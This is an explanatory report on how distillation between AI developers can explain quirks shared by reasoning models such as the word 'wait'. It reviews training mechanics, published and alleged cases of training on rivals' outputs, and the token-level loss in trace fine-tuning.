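# Distillation between AI developers as a source of quirks shared by reasoning models

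## Why a quirk shared by two developers' models can mislead

Distillation means training one model, the student, on text produced by another, the teacher. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the leading laboratories routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. Companies also distil other companies' models, sometimes openly and sometimes, if the accusations are right, in secret. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accuses three Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of harvesting Claude's answers through fraudulent accounts.

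A student model picks up its teacher's habits of wording and procedure along with its skills, so two companies' models can come to behave alike without either company intending it. Anyone trying to explain an odd habit shared by two models has to consider this possibility, which requires some background on how developers make the models.

### How developers make a reasoning model

A language model begins as a base model, which its developer trains only to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of web pages, books and code. The base model can continue almost any document, but it has not been trained to act as an assistant. Two further kinds of training turn it into one.

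In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on questions with finished answers until it reproduces those answers word by word. The examples therefore shape the model's phrasing as much as the facts it learns.

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at a question instead of copying answers. A scoring rule marks each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the method in detail. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and each attempt's value was its reward minus the average reward of the 16, divided by their standard deviation. Suppose four attempts are right and earn 1 point each, while twelve are wrong and earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets a value of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right attempts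 more likely and the wrong ones less likely. It adjusts the probability of the whole attempt, including words that had nothing to do with getting the answer.

The developer's reward design is its choice of what the scoring rule counts and how. In DeepSeek's first experiment, which produced the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the rule gave equal weight to a correct final answer and a correct layout. It did not score the content of the reasoning.

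A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, through training of these kinds, to write out a long stretch of working before it answers. That working is its trace. Given the question of how many minutes pass between 9:40 and 11:15, a reasoning model might write a trace like this invented one:

> Okay, let me work through this. From 9:40 to 10:00 is 20 minutes. From 10:00 to 11:00 is 60, and then there are 15 more, so 85. Let me add that again. 20 and 60 is 80, and 15 more makes 95. So it's 95 minutes.

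The trace opens with a stock phrase and goes back over a sum. Either habit is a quirk if a model shows it at a steady rate across many questions that don't obviously require it.

A developer distils a reasoning model by collecting its traces and using them as the finished answers in supervised fine-tuning, as DeepSeek did when it made a set of small models from R1's output. A student model trained on traces from the invented model above would get better at sums. It would also start saying "Okay, let me work through this", because fine-tuning trains it to reproduce every word of the examples.

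### The inference at stake

Suppose reasoning models from two companies recheck their arithmetic at the same high rate, and the companies share no staff, code or known data. A researcher might reasonably conclude that similar rewards produced the habit independently in each model. If so, the habit would be a general product of this sort of training, the next company's model would probably have it too, and a developer who disliked it should look at its reward design.

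A quirk shared by two developers' models is evidence about the effects of similar rewards only if each model acquired it independently. Developers do use similar rewards, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B as followers of the DeepSeek-R1 recipe. But if one developer trained its model on the other model's traces, the trained model has the quirk because the other did, and it provides no further evidence about rewards.

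Some work unrelated to rewards also assumes that model families are independent. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), a study of how language models represent writing systems, compares models from four families and finds that they err in the same directions. It treats the four as independent and attributes the agreement to the one thing they have in common, text from the web. That may well be right, but if any of the four learned from another's output, their agreement provides fewer than four independent pieces of evidence.

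The word "wait" is a well-documented example of a shared quirk that can mislead. While training DeepSeek-R1-Zero, DeepSeek's researchers saw a sudden rise in "wait" where the model reconsidered a step, and they presented it as a sign of reasoning that had developed from reward alone. Many other developers' reasoning models also write the word, so it looks as if the same rewards had the same effect. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined the training histories of open models to find out when the word appeared. In 18 runs, reinforcement learning was applied directly to base models that lacked the word. Accuracy on a standard set of mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet in 17 of the 18 runs "wait" stayed below 0.05 occurrences per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). In one of those 17 runs, accuracy rose from 10.8%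 to 91.4%, and the word appeared 4 times in about 2.4 million tokens. They also examined 14 models fine-tuned on reasoning traces, again from bases without the word. Thirteen of them wrote it regularly, and the median rate across all 14 was about 3.5 per thousand tokens.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero probably got the word "wait" from its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) gave the base model 500 mathematics problems, and the answers included "Aha" and "wait" before any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can then make such a word more frequent. In OLMo-3, an open model with published checkpoints (versions saved at successive points in training), Kou and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised the frequency of "wait" from 4.9 to 12.4 per thousand tokens.

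This evidence is observational, covers models of at most 32 billion parameters, and counts uses of a word rather than acts of reconsideration. One of the 18 runs also began writing "wait", at 0.29 per thousand, perhaps because its base model already had a latent tendency to use the word. Even so, a researcher who treated "wait" in a dozen reasoning models as a dozen demonstrations of the effect of reward would mostly be measuring the effect of training data.

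### Five origins of a shared quirk

A quirk shared by two developers' models needs explaining only if those models show it more often than other models do on the same questions. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that models from different families give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests, down to shared phrases, and suggests shared data pipelines or contamination by model-written text as possible causes. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects to the baseline, which was the similarity between answers to unrelated requests. Almost any two answers to the same request will look alike by that standard. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, 20% to 32% passed the earlier paper's threshold for similarity. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so the request explains much of the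 reported similarity but not all of it.

If it does stand out, it can have come about in five ways.

- Convergence is the separate appearance of the same quirk in several models because their rewards push the same way. Each model would have developed the habit even if the other had never existed.
- The pretrained prior is the set of tendencies that a base model already has from the text it learned to predict. Two base models that learned from much the same books and web pages will share many of these, and later training may only make them more frequent.
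- Inheritance by distillation is the passing of a quirk from teacher to student through training text. The student's developer put the teacher's answers or traces into the training data for their quality, and the habit came along.
- Model-written text on the web can carry a quirk by accident. People publish what one company's model wrote, another company collects the page along with millions of others, and its next base model learns to predict it.
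- Reuse of the same base model's weights gives two models a common ancestor. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that hold everything a model has learned, so two developers who start from the same published set start with the same habits.

Training on another model's traces can override a student model's earlier habits. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on traces about chemical reactions from Kimi K3, a model by the Chinese developer Moonshot. Backtracking phrases such as "let me reconsider" appeared in all of the student's traces before fine-tuning and in 13% afterwards, close to the 11% in the teacher's traces. However, the researchers had asked Kimi K3 for concise traces and had shown it the right answer in advance, and either may explain why it backtracked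 so little. A student inherits the habits of the text it trained on, which may differ from the habits its teacher displays elsewhere.

Models can pick up quirks accidentally from AI-written text on the web, which is common and becoming more so. DeepSeek's researchers wrote that they deliberately added no model-written text to DeepSeek-V3-Base's training data, but that some of the web pages in it contained many answers from OpenAI's models. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that by August 2026 about 24% of the pages a crawler can reach held text that AI had written or edited. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, report a lower figure, 10% of English-language pages in July 2026, but this is the raw share that one detector flagged, whereas Visokay and colleagues corrected for their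 detectors' mistakes. Among pages from after ChatGPT's release, Bestvater and colleagues put the share at over a third. They also found that em dashes were about twice as frequent as in 2023, and constructions like "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly three times as frequent. Two new models could therefore both overuse the em dash even if neither developer had used the other's product.

Shared weights are easy to confuse with shared training text, because a model can get its weights from one company and its text from another. Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B both descend from Alibaba's base model Qwen2.5-32B, and DeepSeek fine-tuned the latter on R1's traces. A habit common to QwQ and the DeepSeek student could therefore come from their shared base model. R1 has a different base, so any habit it shares with the student can't be explained by a common ancestor.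 Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, treat descent through weights separately from the authorship of the training text. Training text alone can pass on a habit. In *Asking Back* (2026), a conversational habit of a single Llama teacher (Llama is Meta's family of open models) passed to students from three unrelated lines of base models.

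A quirk can have more than one origin. OLMo-3 wrote "wait" at most 0.04 times per thousand tokens after its main pretraining and about 4 times per thousand after mid-training, a later stage of base-model training in which its developers included reasoning traces. When reinforcement learning began, the word looked like part of the pretrained prior, but it had most likely come from those traces. Reward then made it more frequent. Finding a habit in a base model therefore rules out reward as its first source, but the habit may still have been copied from another model.

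### Arbitrary and useful traits

How strongly a shared quirk points to copying depends mostly on whether the quirk affects the model's score. An arbitrary quirk, which has no effect on the score, is much stronger evidence of copying than a useful one, which raises it.

*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) reports that QwQ-32B-Preview, an early version of Alibaba's reasoning model, often begins its responses with "I've got this problem". A reward for correct answers doesn't favor those words over many other openings. Reinforcement learning may still settle on a phrase by luck, since it makes every word of a successful attempt more likely, but two companies' models would then settle on different phrases. If a second company's model opens in the same way, similar rewards are a poor explanation.

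Two developers could each get a model that checks its own arithmetic without any contact between them. A check that catches a mistake turns a wrong answer into a right one, so any reward for right answers favours it. The developers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero gave it no worked examples to imitate during the training that raised its share of correct answers on AIME, a hard school mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces still grew longer and came to include more verification. The habit may have begun in its base model. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) found that models still in pretraining could already correct faulty reasoning after a prompt that ended in "Wait,".

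Hypothetical numbers show how much the evidence for copying depends on the quirk. Suppose there are fifty equally likely opening phrases. Two unconnected models would use the same one about 2% of the time, while a student model would nearly always match its teacher, so a match favours copying by roughly fifty to one. Now suppose that nine in ten models trained for correct answers learn to check their sums. A second model would then be almost as likely to check without copying as with it, so a match favours copying by only about 1.1 to one. Real opening phrases are far from equally likely, though. People often start talking with "Okay", and two base models may well have picked it up from them.

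Shared arbitrary traits are limited as evidence mainly because they count against convergence but not against a common pretrained prior, web text or common weights. Each of these can pass on a pointless habit as easily as a helpful one.

A single behaviour may have both a useful part and an arbitrary part. Going back over a step can raise a model's score, but the word "wait" apparently isn't needed for it, because accuracy rose a long way without the word in the runs that Kou and colleagues examined. Two models that both reconsider their steps have little in common unless they also do it in the same unusual words. A habit that looks sensible may also not be useful. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found that DeepSeek-R1-Zero reflected on its work more often than its base model did, but that its responses with reflection were not necessarily more accurate than those without.

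In *When Agents Look the Same*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a similar distinction to measure how alike models are. They studied models that complete customer-service tasks by calling software tools, and they counted a tool as mandatory for a task if every model that succeeded had used it. The other tools were optional, and agreement on those was more informative. In one product exchange, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2 both looked the customer up by email address first, a step that the task did not need and that OpenAI's GPT-5 skipped. To test the measure, the researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model on 200 of Claude's task records. On their measure, which also covers habits such as double-checking a change after making it, the Qwen model's similarity to Claude rose by 0.13, while its similarity to DeepSeek-R1, which was not used in the fine-tuning, fell by 0.05. A cruder measure,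 which compared the whole sequence of tool calls, rose by 0.23 for Claude and 0.20 for DeepSeek-R1, so it barely distinguished the two. However, an optional step isn't necessarily arbitrary. An email lookup that one task doesn't need might prevent errors in others, and training could reward it for that reason.

Outsiders rarely see the reward used in training, so they can misjudge which habits it did not shape. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models began mentioning goblins in their metaphors, a habit that looks arbitrary. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces it to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the reward tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. The habit then spread to conversations outside the Nerdy setting, and OpenAI found many examples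 of it in the data for fine-tuning a later model. For another company's models to pick up the habit through reward, the company would have had to make much the same mistake, which is possible but not the explanation to assume first.

### The order of work

When two models share a quirk, it makes sense to check first whether text from one could have entered the other's training data. Release dates, published training data and developers' statements often settle this with little work, and if a model came out before its supposed teacher existed, no further study is needed. The next question is whether that text could have passed on this particular quirk. For example, a habit that appears only in reasoning traces is unlikely to be learned from data that contains only final answers.

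If the quirk came from distillation, the student's writing should show other marks of the same teacher, including some unrelated to the quirk. These marks may survive a good deal of further training, since Jang and colleagues could still detect a teacher's syntactic patterns after later reinforcement learning. The next step is to test other possible origins by measuring the quirk in the base model, in models trained with reward but no traces, and in models of the same age trained on the same web data. Only then does it make sense to judge how strong the match is as evidence. A shared opening phrase may be close to decisive if there is a documented channel between the models, but a shared habit of checking sums may be almost no evidence even when the channel is certain.

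## Finding out whether a model was trained on another developer's outputs

A few developers have said publicly whose text they trained on. In most suspected cases, though, the only evidence is an accusation from the teacher's developer or from a government. An accusation helps explain a shared quirk only if it includes the teacher, the student, the dates, and the amount and kind of text. This section starts with the strongest evidence, which is what developers have published or admitted, then covers accusations that include specific models and dates, and ends with those that include few or none.

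### Published and admitted cases

Thinking Machines, an American developer, has been unusually open about using another company's model. It pretrained its model Inkling from scratch, then began the later training with supervised fine-tuning on text from "open-weights models including Kimi K2.5". That stage used a small fraction of the computing power, while most went to reinforcement learning, in which Inkling made more than 30 million attempts at tasks. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reports that the company released Inkling on 15 July 2026.

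A habit found in both Inkling and Kimi K2.5 could therefore have passed to Inkling through training on Kimi K2.5's outputs. The word "including" leaves room for other teachers, however, and the announcement gives neither the number of examples nor whether they contained traces. Fine-tuning on examples takes little computing power, so its small share of the total doesn't mean it had little influence. It comes first and sets the habits that reinforcement learning then strengthens or weakens. Inkling's traces grew terser during reinforcement learning and lost much of their grammatical filler, which Thinking Machines attributes to pressure for efficiency, since no reward targeted the style. A stock phrase from Kimi K2.5 could have disappeared in the same way, so its absence from the finished Inkling wouldn't show that Inkling never had it.

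Academic papers can be more exact. In November 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents, and The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* carries its findings. Three papers stand out:

- In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and translating them with GPT-4o mini. They assembled 10,750 examples in two languages and used them to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further.
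- In April 2025, Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the responses, then trained smaller Qwen models on them.
- In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described having GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several AI agents on programming problems. The plans helped to train a smaller model to organise such work.

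Each paper documents an experiment and doesn't establish what went into the Qwen models that most people use. The Shanghai researchers' model is built on Alibaba's weights but isn't an Alibaba product. Alibaba's paper is more relevant to those models, because a company that has built a way to turn GPT-4o's responses into training examples may well use it again, but that is a guess about later models. The translated examples in the Shanghai project combine o1's reasoning with GPT-4o mini's wording, so a phrase in the student model could come from either.

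On 30 April 2026, an OpenAI lawyer cross-examined Elon Musk in court and asked whether his company xAI, which makes the Grok models, had distilled OpenAI's models. Musk replied that AI companies generally do this. When the lawyer took that as a yes, he answered "Partly", according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI’s Models*. He later told the court that using other AIs to "validate" one's own is standard practice, according to TechRound, citing Reuters. Validation might mean having a GPT model grade Grok's answers, which wouldn't necessarily put any of the GPT model's wording into Grok. The reported testimony includes no model versions, dates or amounts, so it makes copying a plausible explanation for any habit that Grok shares with a GPT model, but not a likely one for any particular pair of models.

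### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic has made the most detailed accusations. In February 2026 it published the total number of exchanges for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, counting one request and Claude's response to it as an exchange. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave newer totals in September and covered more companies.

| Developer | Period | Exchanges | What Anthropic describes |
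|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Reasoning written out on request, grading of answers, rewritten responses to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis and vision, with later attempts to reconstruct traces |
| MiniMax | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |
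| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | Sessions from Xiaomi's own users, replayed through Claude |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Traces from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | Customers' requests passed to Claude, and traces |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Traces from Claude Opus 4.8, and the cleaning of traces |
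| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | Customers' requests passed to Claude, and traces from Opus models |

Alibaba's is the only case in which Anthropic identifies the versions of the student model trained on the text, which it lists as Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Alibaba added the same instruction to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning before the answer, then converted the results into examples for supervised fine-tuning. If this is right, Qwen was trained on text that could pass on habits of reasoning as well as phrasing.

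Alibaba first released Qwen 3.5 in February 2026, before the period that Anthropic's total of 151 million exchanges covers, so Claude's traces could have shaped that release only if Alibaba had begun collecting them earlier. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic told US lawmakers it had counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. The two periods overlap, so the totals can't be added together. But if Anthropic counted the same way both times, at least 120 million of the 151 million exchanges came after 5 June, too late to have shaped any Qwen model that Alibaba finished in the spring.

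The kind of reasoning text a developer collected also matters. In the February account, DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and set it out step by step. Claude was then writing a plausible explanation after the fact, and its habits there may differ from those in the trace it writes while working on a problem. Ordinary users of Claude mostly see a third kind of text, a summary of the trace. A researcher who compares a suspected student model with only one of these could easily miss a habit it learned from another.

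Anthropic has an interest in making these accusations. It competes with the companies it accuses, supports limits on chip exports to China, and wants Congress to make industrial-scale distillation illegal, according to AI Under Heaven, a newsletter on Chinese AI. Outsiders can't inspect its logs, but Anthropic has given specific companies, periods and numbers, which makes its account much easier to disprove than a general complaint.

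### What access logs can establish

A provider's access logs record which account sent a request, when, and what the model wrote back. Anthropic linked accounts to companies through IP addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms. For Moonshot, details in the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. If such a link is correct, the company obtained the model's outputs.

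For a habit to reach a particular student model, the company must also have kept the text, trained that model on it, and used enough of it to make a difference. Logs of requests to Claude usually contain no information about these steps.

Many exchanges had some other purpose. Anthropic states that Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already extracted, so one trace may account for several exchanges. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria and used the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. A student trained that way learns to produce answers that Claude grades highly, which may differ from the answers Claude writes. If Claude gave higher grades to answers that open with a caveat, the student could learn to open with caveats without training on any text Claude wrote. Some developers also wanted questions more than answers, since reinforcement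 learning needs many tasks.

In other exchanges, developers used Claude to serve their customers. Anthropic found that Moonshot passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the responses as Kimi's. DeepSeek did the same with selected users of outside coding tools. Both companies built systems to extract traces for training, but Moonshot may have saved only some of the relayed exchanges.

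Someone who used Kimi through Moonshot's service during those days and noticed that it wrote just like Claude may have been reading Claude's output. In that case, the resemblance would not be evidence about Kimi's training. Researchers can avoid this problem by downloading a model's published weights and running it themselves, which is possible for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's main models.

The number of exchanges is a poor guide to their effect. The Shanghai researchers built their whole training set from about 5,000 of o1's answers, and Yang and colleagues made a Qwen model measurably more like Claude with just 200 task records, so even DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could have mattered a good deal. The effect depends on the share of the student's training examples that came from the teacher. A million responses from Claude would be half of a fine-tuning set of two million examples but only 1%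 of a set of a hundred million. Anthropic can count the responses but can't calculate their share, because only the student's developer knows the size of the set.

Sometimes a provider's records cover some of the training as well as the collection of outputs. According to Anthropic, SenseTime, another Chinese developer, had Claude write its distillation software and then launch and monitor training runs. Anthropic's evidence on MiniMax is more circumstantial. Anthropic noticed the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and matched the timing to the company's public plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax clearly wanted text from the newest Claude, most likely for a model it was then training, but the traffic can't show what share of that model's training examples came from Claude.

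A developer may have trained on another developer's outputs without ever appearing in its logs. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Uren describes a large grey market in which resellers give people in China access to American models and then sell records of the conversations to model developers. The resellers' customers include students, professors, programmers and hobbyists, so heavy traffic through a reseller isn't by itself a sign of distillation.

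The grey market also makes it harder to identify the teacher model. Some resellers charge for a leading model but secretly send requests to a cheaper one. A developer that buys what it believes are Claude's responses may therefore train on another model's, and its student would pick up that model's habits without the developer knowing which model they came from.

### Dates in the American agencies' advisory

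The broadest accusation comes from three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, in their advisory of 8 September 2026 on the distillation of American models by Chinese developers. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China) of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024. For each company, they list American models that it allegedly used.

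Such lists can be checked against release dates. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The agencies write that DeepSeek used twelve American models to train V3 and R1 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but most of the twelve came out after the first R1.

| Teacher named by the agencies | Public release | Could it have fed the first R1? | Earliest DeepSeek release it could realistically have fed |
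|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes | V3 and R1 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes | V3 and R1 |
| "GPT-4 Mini" | July 2024 if this means GPT-4o mini, April 2025 if GPT-4.1 mini | Only if it means GPT-4o mini | V3 and R1, or R1-0528 (May 2025) |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No | V3-0324 (March 2025) or R1-0528 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | Spring 2025 | No | R1-0528 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | April 2025 | No | R1-0528 |
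| "GPT-4 Nano" | April 2025, if this means GPT-4.1 nano | No | R1-0528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No | V3.1 (August 2025) |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | V3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | No | V3.2-Exp (September 2025) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | V3.2-Exp |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No | V3.2 (December 2025) |

Of the models that the agencies say DeepSeek copied, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps GPT-4o mini could have contributed to the first R1, and none of them is a reasoning model. If the first R1 learned to write long traces by copying another company's, it copied a model that isn't on the agencies' list. OpenAI's o1 would be the obvious candidate, since OpenAI had offered a preview of it from September 2024. A habit that the first R1 shares with Claude 3.7 can't have come from Claude 3.7, which was released after R1.

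The list also conflicts with the agencies' time frame. Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all appeared after mid-2025, and Grok 4 only just fits. The most charitable explanation is that DeepSeek kept collecting text for longer, and that the agencies used "R1" and "V3" loosely to include all later versions of both models. Elsewhere they say the campaign has been running since at least late 2024 and give no end date. If this explanation is right, the accusation may be sound for V3.2 but mostly irrelevant to the original R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous. Someone may also have simply got names or dates wrong.

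The lists show other signs of loose compilation. The agencies write that MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro, among others, to improve its M2 model in late 2025, but MiniMax released M2 in October and Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. Moonshot's list includes both "Nano Banana" and "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image", two names for the same image generator. The lists therefore shouldn't be used to support a claim about a specific model version without first checking the dates, though these problems don't show that the accusations are false.

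The claims about Moonshot are more consistent with the models' release dates. The agencies write that Moonshot used GPT-4o data for Kimi K2, which it released in July 2025, when GPT-4o was over a year old. They also write that it extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Moonshot released K3 37 days later, on 16 July. American export controls cut off access to Fable for part of that time. That was long enough to fine-tune a nearly finished model on Fable's text, but not to build one around it. The K3 claim is slightly at odds with Anthropic's September account. Anthropic writes there that Moonshot's relayed requests went overwhelmingly to Opus models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes is Zhipu's.

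The two accounts agree most closely about Z.AI. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) summarises the agencies' finding that by mid-2026 Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop its models' reasoning. Anthropic reports that Zhipu (Z.AI) extracted traces from Opus 4.8 in June. The two accounts may not be independent, however, because Anthropic passes what it learns to the authorities.

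If the agencies are even broadly right, some teacher models were themselves trained on another developer's outputs. If Kimi K2 picked up a habit from GPT-4o and K2.5 kept it, Inkling could have acquired it through K2.5 even if Thinking Machines never used an OpenAI model. Musk's admission and Grok 4's presence on DeepSeek's list suggest a similar route from OpenAI through xAI to DeepSeek. A researcher who finds the same phrase in GPT-4o and Inkling but sees no link between OpenAI and Thinking Machines may have missed an intermediate model.

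### Accusations with few details

OpenAI was the first to accuse DeepSeek, but it has disclosed much less than Anthropic. According to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, OpenAI said in early 2025 that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation, and that DeepSeek was among the companies it had investigated. GMT8 Press describes reports from that January that OpenAI's researchers believed DeepSeek may have trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. The timing makes this possible, which isn't true for most of the agencies' list.

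OpenAI raised the subject again in a February 2026 memo to Congress. OpenAI and Anthropic accused companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax early that year, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Also in February, Google complained of an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini models, Lawfare reports. The number of queries doesn't help explain a shared quirk unless someone can identify which student model was trained on the responses.

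The White House memo of 23 April 2026 is even vaguer. It accuses foreign entities, "principally based in China", of deliberate campaigns to distil American models. That accusation may matter for policy, but it isn't specific enough for a researcher to test.

### What the accused have said

DeepSeek replied in the supplementary files of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of R1 published in Nature that September. The company denied deliberately adding model-written text to DeepSeek-V3-Base's training data, even in the last phase of pretraining, when developers often add their best data. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported a broader statement, that R1's success did not depend on training on rivals' outputs. Taken literally, that statement doesn't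 quite rule out that DeepSeek used them.

The more specific statement is about the base model, V3-Base, but distillation usually happens later, in fine-tuning. R1 went through several later stages, including a first round on a small set of example traces and a larger round of supervised fine-tuning. So that statement and the agencies' claim that DeepSeek generated synthetic data for R1 and V3 could both be true.

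DeepSeek's statement is most useful for R1-Zero, which wasn't trained on example traces. If the statement is accurate, R1-Zero could have picked up another model's habits only from web pages. DeepSeek published R1-Zero's weights, so anyone who finds a suspicious habit in R1 can check whether R1-Zero has it too. If it does, the habit probably wasn't copied on purpose, but a habit that first appears in R1 could have come from the examples used to train R1.

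The Chinese government has mostly defended distillation in general instead of answering specific accusations. At meetings in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials told American officials that distillation was a standard technique, according to a US official interviewed by Reuters. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, made a similar case on 1 August, AI Under Heaven reports. In April, however, China's embassy had called the White House's claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

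The officials have a point that distillation is standard practice. American companies distil their own models, Thinking Machines used a Chinese one, and Musk said under oath that everyone does it. But the argument is about whether distillation is legitimate, and a quirk passes from teacher to student just as well with permission as without. The officials come closer to admitting distillation than denying it when they call it standard practice, but they admit nothing about any particular model. Two people familiar with Chinese developers acknowledged to Reuters that distillation had helped Chinese models catch up, but said that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had helped too.

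AI Under Heaven reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's owner ByteDance, told the company's AI division to stop distilling any model that ByteDance had not made. The Information, a technology news site, attributed the ban to fear of the White House. The Chinese outlet LatePost attributed it to Zhang's view that copying Claude's abilities could narrow the gap but would make it hard to get ahead. ByteDance had distilled from OpenAI's products before it banned the distillation of closed models in 2023. Formally, the main change is that the ban now covers open-weight models too.

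If ByteDance's staff keep to the ban, its future models will be a useful comparison. A habit those models share with Claude would be harder to explain by deliberate copying than the same habit in Qwen or Kimi. The comparison would still be imperfect, because a ban doesn't remove outside text from datasets the company already has, and its base models will keep learning from web pages, many of which contain other models' writing.

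## How training on traces copies a teacher's habits

Supervised fine-tuning on another model's traces can give a developer's own model the habits in those traces. At each position in a trace, the student model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the student's weights to make the token the teacher wrote more likely, whether that token was important, pointless or wrong.

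### The training loss

The loss is the number that this training reduces. For a single trace, it is the sum of the negative logarithms of the student's probabilities for the teacher's tokens:

loss = −log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − … − log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Here x is the question, and y₁ to yₙ are the teacher's tokens in order. Each p is the student's probability for one token, given the question and the teacher's earlier tokens. A token adds nothing to the loss if the student gave it a probability of 100%, and 4.6 if the student gave it 1% (using natural logarithms).

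A teacher model might wrongly add 20, 60 and 15 to get 85, then write "Wait, let me check. 80 + 15 = 95." The table gives invented probabilities for a student model that can already do sums but rarely interrupts itself.

| Teacher's token | Student's probability | Addition to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1% | 4.61 |
| , | 90% | 0.11 |
| let | 50% | 0.69 |
| me | 98% | 0.02 |
| check | 30% | 1.20 |
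| . | 60% | 0.51 |
| 80 | 40% | 0.92 |
| + | 80% | 0.22 |
| 15 | 90% | 0.11 |
| = | 95% | 0.05 |
| 95 | 90% | 0.11 |

Doubling the student's probability for "Wait" would cut the loss by 0.69, and so would doubling its probability for "80", so the loss rewards copying the phrase as much as copying the sum. In this example, the phrase accounts for most of the loss, about 7.1 of 8.5. The student could already do the arithmetic, so most of what it has left to learn is the teacher's way of interrupting itself. The mistaken 85 is also one of the teacher's tokens, so training makes that mistake a little more likely too.

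The training signal in real traces is also uneven. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) measured the loss on each token when they fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on traces from DeepSeek-R1. Even before training, about 55% of the tokens had a loss below 0.1, and many of these belonged to routine steps such as simple sums. The main training signal came from words at turning points in the reasoning, such as "Perhaps", "Another" and "probably". Average loss on a selection of these words fell from 3.54 to 1.53 during training, so the student's typical probability for them rose from about 3% to about 22%.

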